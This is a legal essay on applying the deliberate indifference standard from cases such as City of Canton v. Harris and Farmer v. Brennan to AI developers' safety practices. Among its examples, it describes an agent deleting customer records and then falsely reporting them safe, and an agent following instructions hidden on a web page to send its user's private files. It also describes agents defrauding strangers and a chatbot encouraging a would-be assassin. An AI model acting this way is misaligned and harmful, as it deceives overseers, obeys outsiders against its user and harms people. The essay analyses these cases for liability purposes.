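# Deliberate Indifference as a Liability Standard for AI Developers' Safety Practices

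## What deliberate indifference means and why courts adopted it

Deliberate indifference is a standard of fault in United States law. A person or institution meets it by disregarding a known or obvious risk that its action or inaction will harm others. This is more blameworthy than negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, but less blameworthy than intending the harm. Courts apply the standard mostly to public bodies such as prisons, school districts and cities with badly trained police. A company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models is somewhat like a city that trains police. It prepares a system that will act many times out of its sight, and it may have good reason to expect certain kinds of harm. How far the comparison holds depends on the problem that the standard solved for cities.

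### The arrest of Geraldine Harris

On April 26, 1978, a police officer in Canton, Ohio, stopped Geraldine Harris for speeding while she was driving her daughter to high school. Harris was a fifty-two-year-old homemaker with no history of mental illness, according to an account by the UMKC School of Law. The officer testified that Harris refused to show her license and became uncontrollably upset, while Harris testified that the police abused her. The police arrested her and took her to the station in a patrol wagon.

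According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *City of Canton, Ohio v. Harris* (1989), Harris was sitting on the floor of the wagon when it arrived at the station, and she answered incoherently when asked if she needed medical attention. Inside, she slumped to the floor twice. The officers eventually left her there so that she would not fall again, and nobody called for medical help. The officers released her after about an hour, and an ambulance her family had provided took her to a hospital, where doctors diagnosed several emotional ailments. She spent a week in the hospital and received outpatient treatment for another year.

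Canton's written rule required jailers to send anyone who was semi-conscious or could not explain his or her condition to a hospital, with a supervisor's permission. In practice the shift commander alone decided, and trial testimony suggested that commanders had only first-aid training for making that decision. Harris sued the city and its officials on many grounds. The jury rejected every claim except one, that the city had violated her constitutional right to medical care in custody. It awarded her $200,000 from the city and, as the UMKC School of Law notes, nothing from any individual officer. The jury thus held the city liable even though its written rule was unobjectionable.

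### Why the city needed a fault of its own

Harris brought that claim under Section 1983 (42 U.S.C. § 1983), a federal statute that lets people sue those who violate their federal rights "under color of state law." This means using power granted by a state or local government. Congress passed the statute in 1871 as part of a law aimed largely at Ku Klux Klan violence. It covers every "person" who "subjects, or causes to be subjected," someone to such a violation. From 1961 until 1978, the Supreme Court read "person" to exclude cities.

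The U.S. Supreme Court ended that reading in *Monell v. Department of Social Services of the City of New York* (1978). Women who worked for New York's social services department and its school board had sued because official policy forced them to take unpaid leave during pregnancy before it was medically necessary. The Court held that cities are persons and can be sued under Section 1983. It also held that a local government is liable only for its own policy or custom, a limit known as the Monell rule. Cities therefore do not bear vicarious liability, which would make them liable for an employee's wrong at work merely because they are the employer.

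The limit came from the statute's wording and history. Congress had made one party liable for another's act if it "causes" that act, and the U.S. Supreme Court inferred that employing someone is not enough. The same Congress also rejected the Sherman amendment, which would have made towns pay for damage by rioters even if they had no warning of the riot or no means to stop it. The Court considered the usual policy arguments for vicarious liability, that employers who bear the cost of accidents may prevent more of them and that the cost is better spread over a whole community than left on one victim. It answered only that similar arguments had failed to save the Sherman amendment in 1871. The Monell rule is thus a reading of one statute and does not rest on a finding that vicarious liability works badly. Private companies already bear that liability for their employees under ordinary tort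 law.

Monell was an easy case on this point because the city's leave policy was itself the violation, or, in the phrase courts have repeated ever since, the "moving force" behind it. Canton's hospital rule was lawful. Canton argued that only an unconstitutional policy could make it liable, and on that view Harris would have lost at once. But holding a city liable whenever one of its policies led to an injury would have been no better, because almost any injury can be traced back to some municipal decision. Justice William Rehnquist had made this point in an earlier case about a police shooting, noting that the officer would never have killed the man if the city had not had a "policy" of establishing a police force.

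The justices therefore had to distinguish a city's own wrong from an officer's wrong that a plaintiff blamed on poor training. If ordinary carelessness in training had been enough for liability, nearly every plaintiff could have alleged it, because there is nearly always something a city "could have done" to prevent an incident. Cities would then have been vicariously liable in effect, and the Court adopted a demanding fault standard to prevent that.

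### What the Court required

In *Canton*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city can be liable for inadequate police training only if the failure to train amounts to deliberate indifference to the rights of the people the police encounter. All nine justices accepted this standard. The reasoning depends on the meaning of "policy," which is a choice among alternatives. Doing nothing does not usually look like a choice, but it can fairly count as one when the need for training is plain and policymakers still leave it unmet. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, in a separate opinion, described the required showing as the functional equivalent of a decision by the city itself to violate the Constitution.

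A failure-to-train claim alleges that an institution's inadequate staff training was itself a policy that caused the violation. The plaintiff has to prove three things.

- The training program was inadequate for the tasks that the officers had to perform. It is not enough that one officer learned badly, that someone ran a sound program carelessly on occasion, or that better training would have prevented this particular injury.
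- The city was deliberately indifferent. The need for training must have been so obvious, and the lack of it so likely to lead to violations, that policymakers can reasonably be said to have disregarded it. The Court had in mind needs that are plain from the start, as with officers who carry guns, and needs that repeated violations bring to light, which *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) later made the ordinary route.
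- The gap in training was closely related to the injury and actually caused it. The question for the jury is whether the harm would have happened under a program without that gap, and the Court conceded that this may be hard to answer, since well-trained officers make mistakes too.

The Court gave two further reasons for the high bar. A lower one would have drawn federal courts into endless second-guessing of how cities train their employees, a job for which the Court thought judges unsuited, and it would have strained relations between federal courts and local governments. The second reason has no bearing on a private company, but the first has an obvious application, since judges might well be less comfortable reviewing an AI laboratory's test program than a police academy's syllabus.

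The justices did not decide whether Harris had met the new standard. The evidence in the record fell short of it, but she had tried her case under a more lenient one, so they sent it back to the court of appeals to consider whether she should have another chance to prove her case. O'Connor (1989), in *City of Canton, Ohio v. Geraldine Harris*, thought this pointless. Joined by two colleagues, she pointed out that the police chief from 1971 to 1980 had testified, without contradiction, that he received no complaints about medical care in the city's jails, and that no witness had described an earlier incident of the same kind. In her view, nothing had given the city reason to suspect that officers needed training to recognize emotional illness.

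As she had forecast, the city won. On April 29, 1991, a federal district judge granted it summary judgment, a ruling without trial for a party whose opponent lacks the evidence to win. The lack of training did not amount to deliberate indifference, according to Kearney's (2012) summary of *City of Canton v. Harris*. Harris, the plaintiff in this leading case on the standard, recovered nothing under it. She had been ill with cancer and died that July.

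### The ladder of fault

Deliberate indifference is easier to understand when compared with related legal standards. For example, a man might drive toward a crosswalk on his own street and hit a neighbor.

- Negligence. He glances down at the radio and does not see the neighbor step out. A reasonable driver would have watched the road, and it is no defense that the danger never crossed his mind.
- Gross negligence. He is going at twice the speed limit and typing a message. He still gives no thought to people on foot, but the lapse is extreme.
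- Recklessness. He sees people waiting at the curb and realizes that one of them may step out. He keeps his speed because he is late.
- Knowledge. The neighbor is already in the road. The driver is fleeing a robbery and would prefer a clear street, but he drives on, practically certain that he will hit the man.
- Intent. He hates the neighbor and steers at him.

The drivers on the top two rungs are adapted from Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Borden v. United States* (2021), a sentencing case. She and three other U.S. Supreme Court justices ranked purpose (criminal law's term for intent), knowledge, recklessness and negligence from most to least blameworthy. Courthouse News quoted a description of another driver from the same case, who did not know "to a practical certainty" that he would hit a child but consciously disregarded a substantial risk of hurting someone. That wording follows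 the Model Penal Code, a widely used template for criminal statutes. The code also requires that the disregard be a "gross deviation" from accepted standards, according to the American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* (2021).

In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court placed deliberate indifference above negligence but below purpose or knowledge, and treated it as equivalent to recklessness. The Court called gross negligence a "nebulous" term that in practice usually means about the same as recklessness in civil law.

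That remark makes *Canton* look a little less severe than its language suggests. The court of appeals in Harris's case would have accepted gross negligence, but only where the lack of training made violations "substantially certain to result." The Supreme Court rejected this rule as too broad, yet O'Connor, who considered the new standard strict, explained it in almost the same words. The labels probably matter less than how likely the harm had to be and whether anyone had to be aware of it.

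### Whether someone must actually know

Whether a defendant must actually be aware of the risk depends on who the defendant is. In civil law, a person is usually reckless if they ignore a very high risk that they know about or that is so obvious they should know. A driver who never noticed a crowd at the crosswalk could be reckless under that standard, but generally not under criminal law, which requires actual awareness of the risk. *Canton* follows the civil standard for cities, and *Farmer* adopted the criminal standard for prison officials.

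Dee Farmer was a transgender prisoner serving a federal sentence for credit card fraud. In March 1989 officials moved her from a prison in Wisconsin to a penitentiary in Indiana, a type of prison that typically holds more troublesome prisoners, and placed her in the general male population. Within two weeks, she alleged, another inmate beat and raped her in her cell. The trial court ruled for the officials, reasoning that they didn't know of any danger because she had never told them she was afraid. She asked the Supreme Court to adopt an objective test, which would be met if a reasonable official would have seen the risk.

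The U.S. Supreme Court refused, holding that a prison official is liable only if he knows facts that point to a substantial risk of serious harm and actually concludes that the risk exists. The justices reasoned that the Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and that an official who fails to notice a danger may deserve criticism but has not inflicted a punishment. They still sent Farmer's case back, because the trial court may have put too much weight on her failure to warn officials.

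The subjective test is less generous to officials than it sounds. A jury may infer that an official knew of a risk because it was obvious. He also cannot escape liability by refusing to check what he strongly suspected, which is close to what lawyers call willful blindness. But he is not liable if he honestly believed, even for unsound reasons, that the danger was slight, or if he responded reasonably to a known danger, even if he failed to prevent the harm. Lower courts have found these rules confusing. Newsom (2024), writing for the full federal appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, admitted that the question had "bedeviled" its panels for most of three decades, and then reaffirmed *Farmer*.

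In *Farmer*, the justices gave two reasons for applying the stricter, objective test to cities. First, deliberate indifference defines what counts as punishment in cases against prison officials, whereas in cases against cities it determines when the city is liable for wrongs its employees commit. Second, the justices saw "considerable conceptual difficulty" in searching for the subjective state of mind of a governmental entity. A corporation with several thousand employees has no single mind either, so the objective test looks like the more natural candidate for an AI developer.

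### Prisons, schools and disability law

The phrase "deliberate indifference" entered Supreme Court law before *Canton*, in *Estelle v. Gamble* (Marshall, 1976). J. W. Gamble, a Texas prisoner, complained of inadequate treatment for his back after a bale of cotton fell on him while he was unloading a truck. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the Eighth Amendment, since a prisoner has nobody else to turn to for care. But Gamble's claim against the prison's medical director failed, because medical staff had seen him seventeen times in three months and the decision not to order an X-ray was at most malpractice. Courts applying the standard still distinguish poor care from needs that officials ignore.

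Courts later applied the test to schools. Under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in schools that receive federal money, a school district can owe damages if it is deliberately indifferent to known sexual harassment. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *A. J. T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025) that lower courts then appear to have borrowed the test from those cases for disability law. The plaintiff, a girl with a rare form of epilepsy, could not attend school before noon. Her Minnesota district refused to teach her in the evening, so she received 4.25 hours of instruction a day while other students received 6.5.

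The court of appeals had accepted that the district might have been negligent or even deliberately indifferent, but ruled against her because its precedents required "bad faith or gross misjudgment" in cases about educational services. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that stricter requirement for schoolchildren. It noted that when disabled plaintiffs seek compensatory damages, most appeals courts require them to show that the defendant disregarded a "strong likelihood" that its conduct would violate federally protected rights. The justices left open whether that is the right test, and two of them wrote that they would consider the question in a future case. In this field, plaintiffs use deliberate indifference for yet another purpose, to prove that discrimination was intentional.

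The required likelihood of harm also varies with what the standard is used for. The wording is "so likely" in the *Canton* majority opinion, "substantially certain" in O'Connor's, a "substantial risk" in *Farmer* and a "strong likelihood" in the disability cases. These differences may rarely affect the outcome for a police department, but they could matter a great deal for an AI model, whose chance of failing in any single use may be very small. If a model does something harmful once in a million conversations and people hold a hundred million conversations with it, it will fail about a hundred times. A court would find harm nearly certain if it considered the whole deployment but remote if it considered a single conversation. *Farmer* gives some support to considering the whole deployment, because the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials who know of a serious risk need not know which prisoner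 will attack whom.

### What AI developers do, and what can go wrong

A developer is the company that trains an AI model and releases it or gives access to it. To train a language model, computers first adjust its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Engineers then train it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check, so that it follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Nobody writes the resulting behavior line by line, so the developer finds out much of what the model will do by trying it.

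Before a company releases a model, its staff and sometimes outside specialists try to provoke harmful answers, test whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and observe how it acts when given tools such as a web browser or an email account. The company may add safeguards, such as a second program that screens requests and replies. It then decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what permissions. Developers often release the model with a system card, a report on its tests and known risks. After release, the company can monitor how the model behaves, investigate incidents, and retrain, restrict or withdraw it. A developer's safety practices consist of its testing, safeguards, release decisions, monitoring and incident response. A plaintiff would challenge these as Harris challenged Canton's training of its shift commanders.

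The harm at issue is model misbehavior, which is harmful conduct by a model that its developer did not intend. For example, a company might ask an AI agent to free up storage space, and the agent might delete customer records and then report that they are safe. If a fraudster asks a model for a convincing fake bank notice and gets one, that is misuse, because the harmful aim was the user's. Some incidents involve both, such as when a stranger hides instructions on a web page and an agent that reads the page sends him its user's private files. *Canton* is closer to misbehavior, since the officers were doing the city's work badly and no outsider had turned them against Harris.

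The closer counterpart to the neglected police training program in *Canton* is a developer's safety practices as a whole, rather than its model training. Police training gives rules to someone who already has legal duties of his own and can understand, forget or defy those rules. Model training creates the thing that later acts, so there was no one beforehand who might have known better. A developer could also train a model with great technical care and then release it almost untested. The *Canton* Court warned that one officer's failings may be weak evidence about the program that trained him. That warning applies less to a model, because every copy of a given version has the same weights, and a flaw in one copy is in all of them, even if it shows only under certain prompts. Training in *Canton*'s sense has a narrower counterpart in the training of employees who read incident reports and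 have to decide when to switch off a model.

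## The underlying wrong a plaintiff must prove

Bad training is not unlawful in itself. Harris could challenge Canton's training only because the jury found a violation of her right to medical care. If an officer had called an ambulance at once, she would have had no claim, even with the same poor training.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Heller* (1986) made this a firm rule. Los Angeles police stopped Ronald Heller on suspicion of drunk driving, and he fell through a plate-glass window in a struggle over handcuffs. He sued over the arrest and the force, alleging that a city policy condoned such force. The trial judge heard the claim against one officer first. The jury found for the officer, so the judge dismissed the claims against the city. An appeals court revived them, reasoning that the jury might have excused the officer for following department policy. The justices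 reversed by six votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *City of Los Angeles et al. v. Heller*, because nobody had asked the jury to consider that excuse. If the officer had not violated Heller's rights, it did not matter that department rules might have allowed officers to violate someone's rights.

The rule requires a violation, but it doesn't require that any individual officer be held liable for it. Individual officials often escape liability through qualified immunity, which protects them unless the law they broke was clearly established when they acted. Cities have no such immunity, so a claim against the city can continue even if the officer's immunity defense succeeds. Some appeals courts have also let claims against an institution proceed where several employees together deprived someone of a right but none was individually liable. That approach would help plaintiffs in disputes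 about AI, who may be able to show that something went badly wrong but not which engineer or manager was responsible.

### Where a public body uses the AI

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, though he had not been there. Facial recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video to his driver's license photo. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams alleged that a detective then obtained an arrest warrant by leaving important facts out of the application, that Detroit had no policy on police use of the technology, and that it had failed to train officers in the dangers of misusing it. The police department, however, told Michigan Public that general policies on technology were guiding officers at the time (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024).

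The arrest, rather than the false match, violated Williams's rights if the police lacked probable cause, because the Fourth Amendment binds officers whatever tools they use. His case therefore had the same structure as Harris's, with a human wrongdoer and a city that had allegedly prepared him badly. Williams sued the city, its police chief and the detective, but not the software's maker.

Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and agreed to change its practices. The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

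- New detectives must learn how facial recognition works, what makes a search image unreliable, and why a match alone cannot identify anyone. Sworn officers receive yearly training on the department's rules for facial recognition and lineups.
- Detectives, investigators and supervisors in precinct units that use the technology had to complete a separate course within a year. It covers studies that found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin.
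- Police may not arrest someone on the strength of a match alone, or of a match and a lineup together. They need further independent evidence.
- The department had to audit its past cases back to February 2017 and notify prosecutors of any arrest or warrant that lacked such evidence.

The training program runs for four years, and the court can enforce the agreement throughout. Detroit settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether it had been deliberately indifferent. The settlement still shows concretely what adequate training in the use of an AI tool might contain. Printed warnings seem a poor substitute for such training. The ACLU of Maryland listed at least six lawsuits over arrests that followed false matches, and noted that in most of the known cases police had received a warning about relying on the match and arrested an innocent person anyway.

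Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Detroit by automating the accusation itself. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began operating in October 2013. It searched the records of people who had received unemployment benefits, flagged discrepancies and sent out questionnaires. If someone failed to reply, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud, according to the federal appeals court's 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* It could then start collection, including by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. The plaintiffs alleged that more than 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after its own staff warned that the system was producing too many of them.

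In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants argued that the state had taken their property without the notice and hearing that due process requires. Ruling at an early stage of the case, the appeals court saw no legal difference between a computer cutting off someone's benefits and an official doing so. The state had a duty to give a fair hearing, and it could breach that duty even if no employee made a bad decision when the benefits were cut off. This makes *Cahoo* a purer AI case than *Williams*, where the harm also depended on a detective's actions.

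The evidence later weakened the claim. By 2023, four plaintiffs remained. According to FindLaw's text of the opinion, the agency had sent each of them notices and a chance to appeal months or years before it collected anything. No earlier decision had clearly condemned that procedure, so the court gave two state supervisors qualified immunity without deciding whether the procedure was unconstitutional. MiDAS may have wronged many people, but these four had to prove a violation of their own rights, and they could not do so by showing a high error rate across the system.

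### When a contractor counts as the state

People cannot sue a state for damages under Section 1983, because the U.S. Supreme Court has held that a state is not a "person" under the statute. Cahoo and the others therefore sued individual officials and three companies that had worked on the agency's software. To hold a company liable, they had to show that it had acted under color of state law.

A private company acts under color of state law if its conduct is fairly attributable to the state. Courts look for signs that the company did a job traditionally reserved to government, that officials compelled its conduct, or that it acted jointly with them. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a private doctor who treated North Carolina prisoners under a contract met this test because the state owed the prisoners medical care and had delegated that duty to him. Public funding alone is not enough. In *Rendell-Baker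 v. Kohn* (1982), a private school that received nearly all its funding from government did not act for the state when it dismissed staff. A developer that sells a city its standard chatbot subscription looks more like the school, while one that builds and helps run a system for judging benefit claims looks more like the doctor.

One of the three companies, SAS, left the case early. Its software only produced alerts for investigators and went live after the agency had issued the plaintiffs' fraud findings, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). The other two were much more involved. CSG managed the project and helped write the specification, which called for software that could decide all types of issue without staff. When better information was missing, it also recommended spreading a claimant's earnings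 evenly over a period, which could make honest people appear to have earned money while claiming benefits. FAST configured almost all of MiDAS, trained agency employees to use it and built the templates for its letters.

Both companies said that they were not state actors and that the agency, which had the final say, had caused any harm. In March 2021, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to rule for them without a trial. His *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* treats the agency's decisions as a foreseeable result of the companies' work, even though the agency had not adopted the clearer questionnaires CSG suggested. FAST argued that MiDAS was not a "person" that could act under color of law. Lawson answered with a line from the 2019 appeal, "MiDAS did not create itself." He also rejected FAST's defense that it had followed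 the agency's instructions in good faith. That defense protects a company that relied on the law as it then stood, but Michigan law at the time required the agency's representatives to examine claims.

No jury heard the case against the two companies. Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, reported that the plaintiffs had dropped the suit in January 2024. The 2021 ruling shows that a software company can face a constitutional claim over a system it built for a government. It is weaker authority on deliberate indifference because the companies' main defenses concerned other issues.

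Other cases apply the standard directly to private companies, though only when they act under color of state law, meaning that they do the state's work. The history behind the Monell rule has no obvious bearing on corporations, but the federal appeals courts that have considered the question have generally extended the rule to these companies. *Tsao v. Desert Palace* (2012) involved a Las Vegas casino whose guards could issue citations under an arrangement with the police. A gambler they had detained sued, and the appeals court required her to prove that the casino's own policy or custom had caused a violation. She lost on that claim because she could not show deliberate indifference.

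Some judges have doubts about the extension. In *Shields v. Illinois Department of Corrections* (2014), a private medical contractor treated a prisoner's torn tendon poorly. A panel of the appeals court in Chicago followed its precedents and ruled against him, but questioned whether companies deserved protection from vicarious liability. It also observed that the contractor's system had spread responsibility for his care so widely that no single person had been deliberately indifferent. A developer's release process could easily produce the same result if one team trains a model, another tests it and a third decides to ship it.

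Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, in *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019), argued that courts should treat AI vendors as state actors when their systems make or shape government decisions. They were concerned about a gap in accountability, because an agency may say it doesn't understand the system it bought, while the vendor says it is a private business with trade secrets and no constitutional duties. They thought an AI vendor differs from an ordinary supplier because it may provide much of the decision as well as the tool, and that courts could adapt the existing tests for state action to reflect this.

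Their argument fits MiDAS well. It is harder to apply to a company that sells one general model to banks, schools and police departments and may know little about how a particular agency uses it. The U.S. Supreme Court has also read the traditional-function test narrowly, requiring in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) that government have performed the function exclusively. Plaintiffs would probably do better to argue that the company acted jointly with officials. But a company that counts as a state actor will usually get the benefit of the Monell rule too, which would complicate the plaintiffs' case.

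### The gap for a purely private developer

Most people harmed by an AI model will have no public body to blame. If a shop's AI agent deceives a customer into paying for goods that do not exist, or a companion chatbot torments a teenager, the Constitution generally gives the victim no rights against the shop, the app or the developer. The model has no duties of its own either. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) compares its position to an animal's, because the law treats it as property and a victim has to sue a person or company behind it. Liability under *Canton* presupposes an employee who failed to provide something owed to the victim, and there is no such employee in these cases.

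The gap is fairly small for physical injury, because a developer whose carelessness leads to a broken leg can be liable for negligence even if no one else did wrong. But as Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence law offers a remedy for purely financial loss, severe distress or wrongful confinement only in limited circumstances. In the classic case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit for a client, and a lender who relied on it could not recover its losses from them in negligence. By the same logic, a developer that carelessly released a model prone to fraud would not be liable to the fraud's victims in negligence.

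The requirement of an underlying wrong limits the harms that count. A city, for example, must be indifferent to people's constitutional rights. A court could drop the requirement for developers and ask only whether the developer disregarded an obvious risk of harm, but "harm" would then include a user's disappointment at a dull answer or grief at the withdrawal of a favorite chatbot. To apply deliberate indifference to developers, courts or legislatures need some way to specify which outcomes a developer may not disregard.

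### Conduct that would be a crime if a human did it

Two state laws already describe machine behavior by comparing it with human crime. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. As Ramakrishnan notes, these risks include a model, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. New York's RAISE Act, as first enacted, was broader and covered conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Either definition could replace the officer's violation in *Canton*, though neither was written to decide private lawsuits. A plaintiff would prove that the model did what the definition describes, and then that the developer had disregarded the risk.

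The comparison is easy when the act itself is enough to show the wrong. If an agent empties a stranger's bank account, few people will need to debate its state of mind before calling the act theft. The comparison is much harder when the same words could be innocent or criminal. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man in England who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and later encouraged him. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him on royal grounds. Krook thinks a human who had written those replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since English law requires very little encouragement.

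English law also requires that an accessory intend to assist or encourage the crime. A human friend who believed Chail and encouraged him would therefore be guilty, while a stranger who thought the conversation was a role-playing game might not be. Krook accepts that an AI cannot have a guilty mind under current law. Ramakrishnan, however, argues that an agent which pursues ends in the service of goals has an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

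Mukherjee and Chang propose avoiding the dispute by looking at observable features of the system. Whether it pursues goals would stand in for intent, how it predicts results for foresight, and its safety architecture for the care it took. The first two might help a court apply the human comparison. The third is less suitable here because safety architecture is largely the developer's work. A court that used it to decide both whether the model had done wrong and whether the developer was at fault would be counting the same evidence twice.

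Even a generous version of the test would miss much ordinary misbehavior. Both state laws concern disasters. California's threshold is more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and New York's original text set a similarly high one. A court could drop the thresholds and keep the comparison to human conduct, but the test would still cover only conduct that is criminal. It would miss an AI agent that carelessly deletes customer records while tidying a disk, because a human clerk who did the same would usually have committed no crime. It would also miss a chatbot that persuades a lonely user to give up his friends, since a person who did that would not be committing a crime either.

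Adding torts to crimes would bring in some of these cases, including deliberate confinement and outrageous conduct that causes severe distress. But adding negligence would be a mistake. To decide whether a model was "negligent," a court would have to decide what a reasonable model would have done, and Ramakrishnan gives good reasons to avoid this. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, one might call it careless. If it copied the answer from a database its developer had supplied, the court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its developer. The user is equally ill in both cases, and the developer may be equally to blame. There is also no obvious human standard for judging an AI assistant that runs an entire house and burns it down.

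### A duty of care that borrows from other wrongs

Ramakrishnan's own proposal keeps the list of human wrongs but puts the duty on the developer. Courts would require developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that behave in ways that would be intentional torts or crimes for a comparable human. The model's behavior would identify the kind of harm, and the developer would be liable for its own carelessness in allowing that harm, whether or not the model had breached any duty.

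He prefers this narrower duty to a general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss, which would be too broad. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, some users described their reaction as grief, and a general duty might have let them sue. A duty to prevent others from committing fraud would also be too broad, since it could make someone liable for teaching programming to a teenager who later became a swindler. The narrower duty would cover the agent that defrauds strangers to keep its user's business profitable, and a store's security system that locks in an innocent shopper.

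He defends the duty on several grounds. Developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behavior, and those promises may have reduced the pressure for regulation. Courts have created new wrongs, such as invasion of privacy, when the old ones lagged behind ordinary moral opinion. They have also been more willing to protect people from financial loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care. A developer also has a closer connection to its model's conduct than an employer has to an employee's, because it made the model and gave it its tendencies.

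The argument from promises seems the weakest, since, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges, a victim will rarely have heard of the promises, let alone relied on them. The comparison with employers is stronger and has some support in recent case law. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let a negligent supervision claim go forward against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the plaintiffs alleged that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behavior that he might commit fraud. Negligent supervision is the closest thing in private law to a failure-to-train claim. The case shows that courts can hold an institution responsible for its own failure to control a dangerous agent, even when the loss is of a kind that would ordinarily bar a negligence claim.

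A plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer was careless, which may require experts she cannot find. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to work for them or depend on them for access. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a behavioral malfunction doctrine, under which a plaintiff could get to a jury just by showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could then find the developer careless without further evidence, but would not have to. Products liability has a similar rule in many states for products that plainly malfunction. Conduct that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it would count as a malfunction, and a breach of a clear safety expectation might too. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would qualify on either ground.

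The malfunction doctrine fits negligence better than deliberate indifference. A bizarre failure may suggest that someone was careless, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk was known or obvious beforehand, and a truly bizarre failure may be evidence that it was not. Ramakrishnan also wants ordinary negligence to apply to developers, though he would consider requiring gross negligence or recklessness for more remote participants, such as data suppliers, outside testing firms and companies that rent out computing power. A legislature that combined his list of wrongs with a deliberate indifference standard would treat developers as leniently as he would consider treating those remote participants.

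Even this duty leaves out some harms, such as those caused by honest bad advice. If a model wrongly assures a small business that it owes no tax, and the business later pays a large penalty, the loss is financial and nobody meant to deceive. A human acquaintance who said the same thing would have committed neither a crime nor an intentional tort. Ramakrishnan would consider borrowing from other bodies of law, for instance when a customer relies on an unauthorized offer from a customer service model. But each extension needs its own argument, and he admits that some will be difficult. For example, liability for publishing someone's private facts currently requires recklessness, so a negligence version would hold developers to a stricter rule than the one for people who publish such facts themselves.

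### Building agents that follow the law

A more ambitious answer is to give AI agents legal duties. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, above all in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to its user only within the law and would refuse an order to commit a crime. The paper calls this practical because current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so engineers need not translate each statute into code. It also proposes that the law impose duties directly on agents, which would not require giving them the rights of people.

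Giving AI agents legal duties would supply the underlying wrong that *Canton* requires. If an agent breached its duty, a court could ask whether the developer had been deliberately indifferent to the likelihood of a breach. The developer's training and testing would have a definite target, as police training does. If test results showed that an agent regularly broke a particular law under pressure to finish a task, the developer would know both the risk and the rule at stake. Because an agent has no money, the victim would still need a claim against the developer or the user to be compensated.

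The proposal also depends on which laws the agent must follow and how well it can apply them. Lawyers disagree about the reach of many statutes, and an agent that refused every legally doubtful request would be of little use to a journalist or a defense lawyer. A rule limited to core criminal and constitutional law would avoid many of these disputes but cover less of the harm. Even an agent that broke no law that applies to people could still give the mistaken tax advice in good faith, or slowly make a user more isolated and unhappy.

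## Notice from a pattern of earlier harms

A plaintiff who has proved an underlying wrong must also show that the institution had notice that such wrongs were likely. The institution had actual notice if it knew of the risk, and constructive notice if the law treats it as having known because the risk was too plain to miss. Plaintiffs usually try to prove either kind with a history of similar harms. The leading case on what counts as such a history is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connick v. Thompson* (2011), which arose from two prosecutions in New Orleans.

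### The blood test in John Thompson's case

In December 1984, a gunman killed Raymond Liuzza Jr. in New Orleans. Police arrested John Thompson for the murder. After his photograph appeared in a newspaper, three siblings identified him as the man who had tried to rob them in an unrelated attack. The robber had bled on one sibling's trousers, and a technician had cut out a piece of the stained cloth.

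The prosecutors tried the robbery first. According to Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's account, they reasoned that a conviction would discourage Thompson from testifying at the murder trial and would support a death sentence. Two days before the robbery trial, they received a laboratory report that the robber had type B blood. Thompson had type O blood, but they never gave the report to his lawyer. On the first day of the trial, one of the prosecutors, Gerry Deegan, took the cloth out of the police property room, and nobody has found it since. The jury convicted Thompson, so he chose not to testify at the murder trial, and he was sentenced to death.

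In 1994 Deegan, who was dying, told a friend that he had deliberately hidden blood evidence. The friend, a former prosecutor, kept this to himself for five years. In April 1999, about a month before Thompson's execution date, a private investigator found a copy of the report in the crime laboratory's files. Courts threw out both convictions, and in 2003 a new jury took thirty-five minutes to acquit Thompson of murder. He had spent eighteen years in prison, fourteen of them on death row.

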